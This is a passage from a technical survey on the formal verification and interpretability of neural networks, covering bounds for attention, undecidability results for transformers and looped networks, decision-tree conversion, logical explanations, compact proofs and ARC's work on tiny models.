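Halving the interval divides the gap between the two lines by four, but no finite number of splits closes it, so branch and bound may never settle a property that only just holds. A ReLU, by contrast, becomes exactly affine after a single split.

There may be no algorithm that decides such cases exactly. Tarski's algorithm handles addition and multiplication but not the exponential function, which tanh and most other smooth activations involve. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that an algorithm for formulas with exponentials exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

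A tolerance avoids the problem. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) requires the answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. The paper proves that this version is NP-complete for all common smooth activations, even in networks with at most six neurons per layer, so smoothness does not remove the worst-case difficulty.

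### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention layers. In such a layer, each word or image patch has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query of one position with the keys of all positions to get a score for each, then turns the scores x₁, …, xₙ into positive weights that add up to 1. The function for this is softmax:

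pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)).

The output is the values averaged with these weights. Attention has no branches, so it adds no paths. But it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and it includes exponentials and a division, so the result is not affine.

Interval bounds are simple to compute. The weight pᵢ rises with its own score xᵢ and falls with the others, so it is smallest when xᵢ is at its lower limit and all other scores are at their upper limits. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 1, their weighted average is exactly 1, but the interval bounds give a range from 0.24 to 1.76 because they treat the weights separately and don't require them to add up to 1. For two positions, we can enforce this constraint by writing the average as v₂ + p₁(v₁ − v₂).

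Products need bounds of their own. If q is at least l and k is at least m, then (q − l)(k − m) cannot be negative, so

qk ≥ mq + lk − lm,

which is linear in q and k. If both lie between −1 and 1, this says qk ≥ −q − k − 1. At q = k = 0 the bound is −1, although the product is 0. Such gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

Researchers are working on tighter bounds for transformers. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) cites convex bounds on softmax by Wei and colleagues, as well as work on whole transformers by Shi and colleagues and by Bonaert and colleagues. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts from a relaxation and refines it.

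These methods can still handle only small transformers. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had at most 76,000 parameters. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) describes transformers as "largely out of reach" compared with feedforward networks. Albool and Shoukry obtained guarantees only for a polynomial network trained to imitate part of TinyBERT, a compact language model. They tested empirically how well those guarantees carry over to TinyBERT itself.

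In theory, how hard a transformer is to analyse depends much on whether its input length is limited. The basic question is whether a transformer that answers yes or no says yes to at least one input. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proved that no algorithm can always answer this question for a class of transformers whose attention goes entirely to the highest score. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports that Sälzer and colleagues have since proved the same for softmax transformers with two layers, and that the one-layer case is open. Roughly, this is because an input of unlimited length can contain the record of any computation, and the transformer only has to check the record.

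The question becomes decidable if the length is limited or the arithmetic has a fixed width, but answering it may take a great deal of computation. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* proves that, for one class of two-layer transformers with finite arithmetic and bounded inputs, showing that a given output never occurs is co-NP-complete. Proving a ReLU network safe is also co-NP-complete.

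### Networks applied to their own output

Some networks run repeatedly, with each output used as the next input. The loop may never halt, even though each run always does. Bournez and colleagues prove that such a loop can carry out any computation, even if the network has only four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in each layer.

Their construction stores the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the digits of a few numbers. They use the base-4 encoding from the fifth section, here with the digits 1 and 3 for the symbols 0 and 1. A number that starts with 1 then lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 5/6 and 1. Two ReLUs can read the first symbol:

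b = 3·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 3·ReLU(x − 5/6).

The value b is 0 in the lower range and 1 in the upper range. To delete the first digit, the network computes 4x − (1 + 2b). For example, 13/15 is 0.3131… in base 4, so b = 1 and the result is 52/15 − 3 = 7/15, or 0.1313… in base 4. Dividing by four and adding a digit in front reverses the step.

One of the four numbers holds the memory to the left of the machine's current position, another holds the machine's state and the rest of the memory, and a third holds intermediate results. These three were already enough for inputs that encode a memory exactly. But a verifier checks whole ranges of inputs, which include numbers such as 2/3, where b = 1/2 and the machine would read half a symbol. The fourth number therefore permanently marks any run that reads an invalid digit.

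The complexity of checking whether such a loop can reach a forbidden state depends on the limit on the number of rounds:

- If the limit is written as one stroke per round, the problem is NP-complete, because we can unroll the loop into an ordinary network of similar size.
- If the limit is an ordinary binary number, the problem is NEXP-complete (NEXP is another name for NEXPTIME). Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a million rounds. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, and that does not depend on any unproved conjecture.
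- With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

A network is therefore guaranteed to halt only when the number of passes is fixed. A program that runs a network until the network's output meets some condition is as hard to analyse as any other program with a loop.

However, the construction needs numbers with unlimited precision, and a 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about twelve base-4 digits. With four such numbers, the loop has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so a deterministic loop must eventually repeat a state. In principle, one could answer every question about the loop by running it until that happens, but at a billion rounds a second this could take 10²² years.

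### Language models

A language model calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps in this way can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of positions. So no algorithm can always decide whether an idealised model with no limit on the length of its text will ever produce a given token.

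Actual models have a maximum text length and finite precision, so the question is decidable for them, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

A single pass of a language model is also a simple program, made up of a few kinds of operation in a sequence fixed by the length of the text. The worst-case difficulty remains too, because transformers contain feedforward layers. These usually have smooth activations such as GELU, for which even the version of the problem that allows a tolerance is NP-complete.

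Softmax and GELU are curved, so a language model that uses them has no table of regions and formulas like the one for the seven-neuron network, however large the table. The counts of linear pieces and the decision trees with affine leaves therefore do not apply to such a model.

The verification results for images do not transfer directly either. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the competition's transformers. VGGNet16 is about that size, but it is a convolutional network with ReLUs, and the proofs about it covered only tiny changes to single photographs.

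For text, the closest equivalent is a small change to the numbers that represent each word. A proof for such changes covers replacing a word with a synonym if the synonym's numbers are close enough, but not rephrasing the whole request.

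## Whether a linear piece explains a decision

A small enough ReLU network has a complete table of regions and formulas. For any answer, the table shows which inequalities the input satisfied and which weighted sum gave the output. Whether that counts as an explanation depends on what we want from one. A description is faithful if it agrees with the network on every input, and intelligible if a person can use it, for example to predict the network's answer or notice a mistake. The network's own program is already faithful, so an explanation must also be intelligible.

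### The case for paths

Many popular explanation methods are only approximately faithful. LIME, for instance, fits a simple formula to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. SHAP takes the difference between the network's output and an average output and divides it among the input features by a rule from game theory.

On a single path, the network is already a weighted sum, so there is no need to fit one. At (10, 2), the seven-neuron network computes a + 6b − 16, so raising b by 0.1 raises the output by exactly 0.6. Together, the paths form a decision tree, which people can follow like a flow chart if it is small.

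In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) built RENTT, a tool for this conversion. It multiplies out the weight matrices along each path, as symbolic execution does, but only for activation patterns that occur in a given dataset. The table shows the sizes of some of the trees.

| Task | Neurons in the two hidden layers | Nodes in the tree |
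|---|---|---|
| The function \|x\| | 8 and 4 | 39 |
| Wine quality | 8 and 4 | 68 |
| Car evaluation | 8 and 4 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 64 and 32 | 7,638,684 |

For large networks, the running time of an earlier converter grew roughly as the 19th power of the number of neurons, while RENTT's grew as a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory. They have implemented RENTT only for fully connected networks.

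RENTT is fast because it leaves out most of the tree. If a new input has an activation pattern that doesn't occur in the dataset, the input reaches a point in the tree with no matching branch, and the user needs the original network to continue. The tree is therefore exact on the dataset but, unlike a TADS, not on every possible input.

The trees can still show that a network is simpler than it looks. In some experiments, a network with non-linear layers turned into a tree with a purely linear formula, which suggests the architecture was larger than the task required. The trees also record how many examples follow each path, so a developer can see which paths had little training data.

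### Reading a leaf

Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are "too complex to understand", since every test is a weighted sum of many features. They therefore summarise each leaf by two numbers per feature: the effect, which is the feature's coefficient, and the contribution, which is the coefficient times the feature's value. DeepCheck's best pixel ranking used the same product. For a network trained on 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, RENTT gave the first feature an effect of 4, matching its coefficient in the formula.

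On all the datasets, the contributions differed greatly from the values from LIME and SHAP. The average relative error was over 150%, and over 10,000% in one classification task. Monke and colleagues call their own values the ground truth and conclude that LIME and SHAP fail to reproduce it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a network computes |x| and its average output is 0.5. At x = 0.5, the leaf's formula is x, so x contributes 0.5. SHAP gives 0, because the output equals the average. Both numbers are correct given their baselines, which are zero for the leaf's formula and the average output for SHAP. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that the different baselines account for much of the gap on the simple functions.

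### How long an exact explanation is

An exact formula may hold only in a tiny neighbourhood. In the 20-fold sawtooth, each piece is about a millionth wide. The formula at a typical point might correctly give a slope of 1,048,576, but a millionth further on the slope is −1,048,576. Someone who used the slope to predict whether a visible change in x would raise or lower the output would be wrong about half the time.

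A full description of a path can also take more numbers than the network has parameters. The digit classifier from the first section has 8,180 parameters. One path through it has thirty inequalities and ten scores, each with 784 coefficients and a constant, which makes 31,400 numbers. The scores alone take 7,850 numbers, and without the inequalities they don't show why the input took this path.

Even the 785 numbers for the winning score are not a reason in the ordinary sense. A person might say that an image shows a 7 because it has a horizontal bar at the top and a slanted stroke below. The weighted sum has no term for a bar or a stroke. A viewer may recognise one when the coefficients are drawn as a picture, but the concept comes from the viewer, not from the sum.

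The whole tree is a worse explanation than a single linear piece. The forest network has 54 inputs, 96 hidden neurons, seven outputs and 5,831 parameters. Its tree has 7.6 million nodes, about 1,300 times the number of parameters. Each node has its own weighted sum, and the tree covers only paths that occur in the data. Nobody could learn more by reading the tree than by reading the network's weights.

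Supporters of path decomposition reply that nobody needs to read the whole tree. We can answer a specific question by building a partial tree, restricting the inputs or subtracting one network's tree from another's, as in the second section.

This reply works well for narrow questions about small networks. But it uses the tree for computation, and the resulting tree can still be unreadable. For example, Schlüter's tree for the difference between the two versions of the census network had over 800,000 nodes. A program can search these nodes for the largest group of people affected, but a person then has to interpret the result.

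### Features that force the decision

A logical explanation is a condition on the input that guarantees the network's answer. The simplest kind is a set of features that force the decision: as long as they keep their values, the answer stays the same whatever the other features are. Consider a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 that answers "yes" when

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)

is positive. Suppose all three inputs are 1. Then x₁ = 1 forces the answer on its own, since the sum is at least 1 for any values of x₂ and x₃. The pair x₂ = x₃ = 1 also forces it, but neither of the two does so alone. The smallest explanation is therefore x₁ = 1.

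Earlier tools find such sets by freeing one feature at a time and using a verifier to check whether the answer can now change. If it cannot, the feature stays free. The result depends on the order in which features are freed. In the example, freeing x₁ first leads to the pair {x₂, x₃}, and freeing x₂ first leads to {x₁}. The method also needs at least one verification per feature, so at least 784 for a digit image.

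Sets of fixed features cannot describe relations between features. Suppose the seven-neuron network answers "yes" when its output is positive, and both inputs may range from −10 to 10. At (3, 0) the answer is "no", and b = 0 is enough to force it. But the condition

a + 2b < 6 and −a + 2b < 6

also forces "no", and it covers many points with other values of b. It says that k2 and k3 are off, in which case the output is −k1 and cannot be positive. This single reason applies on eight of the network's thirteen paths.

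A solver can find conditions of this kind automatically. It starts from two statements that contradict each other, "the input is this one" and "the network gives some other answer". Craig interpolation then uses the proof of the contradiction to replace the first statement with a broader one that still contradicts the second. This takes only one call to the solver, but the call is slow because the solver has to analyse the entire network.

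Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, speed it up with the activation pattern of the input. They tried three settings:

- The solver first tries each neuron in the state it has for this input, but may switch it.
- The tool fixes every neuron in that state and adds the path condition to the explanation, so that the guarantee remains correct.
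- The tool leaves free only the neurons that switch between this input and a nearby one with a different answer, and fixes the rest.

The tests covered networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons, with time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The older interpolation method never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new settings worked on much deeper networks, although fixing every neuron led to timeouts on the deeper digit and CIFAR-10 networks. Leaving some neurons free usually gave the best or second-best times.

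In networks with up to four layers that predict heart-attack risk, explanations confined to a single path covered more of the input space than those without that restriction. Every unrestricted explanation lay inside the corresponding single-path one. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the regions were still large and that their simpler constraints were easier to generalise. So in some small trained networks, a linear piece covers enough inputs to be useful. This comparison used an interpolation method that stays close to the original input. With broader methods, the two explanations often overlapped without either containing the other.

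The explanations are guaranteed to be correct, but the formulas can take up megabytes. People need separate tools to visualize them, for example as a picture of how far each pixel can darken.

### The cost of finding a short explanation

Finding the smallest set of features that forces a decision is harder than verification. The problem is to determine whether fixing some small set of features gives the same decision for all values of the others. This problem has the same form as the search for a backdoor trigger in the fifth section, and in 2020 Barceló and colleagues proved that it is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks with true-or-false inputs.

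For a single weighted sum with a threshold, they showed that the problem takes only polynomial time. We can rank the features by how far each could lower the sum, then fix them in that order until the remaining features can't change the decision. In the example, x₁ could lower the sum by 2 and the others by 1 each, so x₁ comes first. A linear piece therefore makes short explanations easy to find, as long as the changes considered stay within it. For a class of decision diagrams that includes ordinary decision trees, the problem is NP-complete, so converting a network into a tree does not by itself make short explanations easy to find.

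Explaining a network by its parts is similarly hard. A circuit is a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces some behaviour of the whole network, such as the four-neuron slice for the input (10, 2) in the eighth section. In 2025 Adolfi and colleagues analysed many versions of the problem of finding circuits. They proved that many are intractable, in several cases even when an approximate answer is enough, but that some more modest versions have fast algorithms.

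These are all worst-case results, like those on verification in the fifth section. A shorter analysis of a trained network therefore has to rely on structure that the worst cases lack.

### Units shared by many regions

Most interpretability researchers look for that structure in features and circuits rather than in regions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or the subject of a sentence. One feature can play the same role in a vast number of regions, just as "k2 and k3 are off" did in eight of them.

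Features are hard to identify because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed the "polytope lens" as a remedy. They studied how the later ReLUs divide a hidden layer's possible values into polytopes, the many-sided regions on which the rest of the network is affine. There are far too many polytopes to study one at a time, so they grouped those with similar patterns of on and off neurons.

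The study reported that, in image classifiers and language models, such groups of polytopes could pick out a single meaning where a neuron or a direction in the layer could not. It also found that polytope boundaries were denser where the meaning changed. This suggests that the polytopes of trained networks are not arranged at random, and that groups of them may be useful units of analysis. But the study did not use the groups to produce a shorter proof of any property of a network.

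Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, ignore the regions. They divide an input into about ten parts, such as words or image patches, and hide every possible combination of them, which gives 1,024 masked versions for ten parts. They then write the network's output as a sum of effects. Each effect applies either when all the parts in some group are visible (AND) or when at least one is (OR). In a film review, for example, "not" and "good" might have a joint effect that neither word has alone.

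On average, only 10 to 79 of roughly 2,000 possible effects were noticeable, depending on the network, and the 100 largest reproduced the outputs on the masked versions almost perfectly. The networks included language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Any function of ten parts, each either visible or hidden, can be written exactly as a sum of 1,024 AND effects, so the match is evidence of structure only because it needed so few effects.

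Some effects also recurred across inputs. In photographs of people with glasses, a list of 100 effects covered 83% of the noticeable effects in an average image. But the method describes masked copies of one input at a time, so it gives no guarantee about inputs with a changed word or a slightly darker patch, which verification has to cover.

### Proofs that use an explanation

If an explanation captures real structure, it should make proofs about the network shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee and a complicated one gives a long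 proof.

The transformers had one attention layer and no ReLUs, so they had no separate paths. The cases to check were the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. By studying the weights, Gross and colleagues found that the models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, and copy the number that receives the most attention. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees:

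| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one bounding trick | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes an average. If the model is right whenever the numbers other than the largest and the last are all equal, it is also right when they are mixed. This step cuts the work by a factor of four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

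The bounding trick in the last row addresses the problem that made intervals too loose in the seventh section. Suppose we want the minimum of y + (−y + z/10), with y and z between −1 and 1. Bounding the two parts separately gives −1 − 1.1 = −2.1, which is too low because it uses y = −1 in the first part and y = 1 in the second. The trick first moves the average of the second part over z, which is −y, into the first part. This leaves 0 and z/10, so the bound is −0.1, which is exact. The move helps only if most of the second part's variation comes from y, and the explanation of the model shows where that is true.

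Better explanations also gave better guarantees for the same amount of work. But the shortest proofs guaranteed much less than the models' true accuracy, because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. The matrix that controls attention is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. It is a product of smaller matrices, each with a small remainder that the explanation does not cover. A proof that bounds each remainder separately has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way, which makes the bound useless. In the actual models the remainders mostly cancel, and there may be no short description of why.

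### Models with ten to 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, has since tried to explain even smaller models completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The most studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks, so they apply the same few ReLU neurons once per number.

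For a list of two numbers, ARC wrote a perfect version by hand:

```
p = max(0, x0)
q = max(0, -x0)
r = max(0, x1 - p + q)
s = max(0, p - q - x1)
score0 = r - s
score1 = s - r
```

Since p − q = x₀, the score for the first position is x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second is x₀ − x₁. The smaller number, which is the second largest of the two, therefore gets the higher score. The program has four feasible paths whose input regions have nonzero area, but all four have the same formula, so subtraction explains the whole network.

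The trained version has ten parameters and only approximates this. ARC examined each of the network's six linear regions and found that the network should err on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples to estimate the rate with similar precision.

ARC counts such a deduction as an explanation if it predicts the model's accuracy from the weights. ARC measures the length of the explanation in bits. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, and finding that two coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds about eleven. The explanation of the ten-parameter model took about 40 bits in total. ARC regards a model as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

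By this standard, a list of regions cannot explain a deep network. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the list would take far more bits than the weights. ARC considers one model with 32 parameters, which takes three numbers as input, more or less understood, but even for that model it had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases it checked.

The next model has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found features in it, including two neurons that together approximately track the largest number so far. One stores the previous maximum, and the other stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 1, 5, they hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 0, then 3 and 2. Their sum is the maximum so far, or 0 if every number so far is negative.

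In the idealised form of this circuit, each of the ten numbers may or may not set a new record, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. The final sum has only eleven formulas, one for each number and one for 0, and the phrase "the largest so far" describes all of them. This is the clearest example here of a feature that replaces a long list of regions with an accurate, understandable description.

But it covers only a small part of the model. ARC could describe five of the sixteen neurons this way, while most of the other eleven have dense connections that make the approach difficult. The approximation errors are also more serious for more complex neurons. ARC has not used its partial understanding to estimate accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation, and says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*,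 Hilton (2026) still described models of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

Estimating a network's average behaviour does not always require learned structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of wide feedforward networks (MLPs) without running them on any inputs. The method is substantially more efficient than random testing, even though such networks can have far too many regions to list. However, it applies to networks with random weights, before any training.
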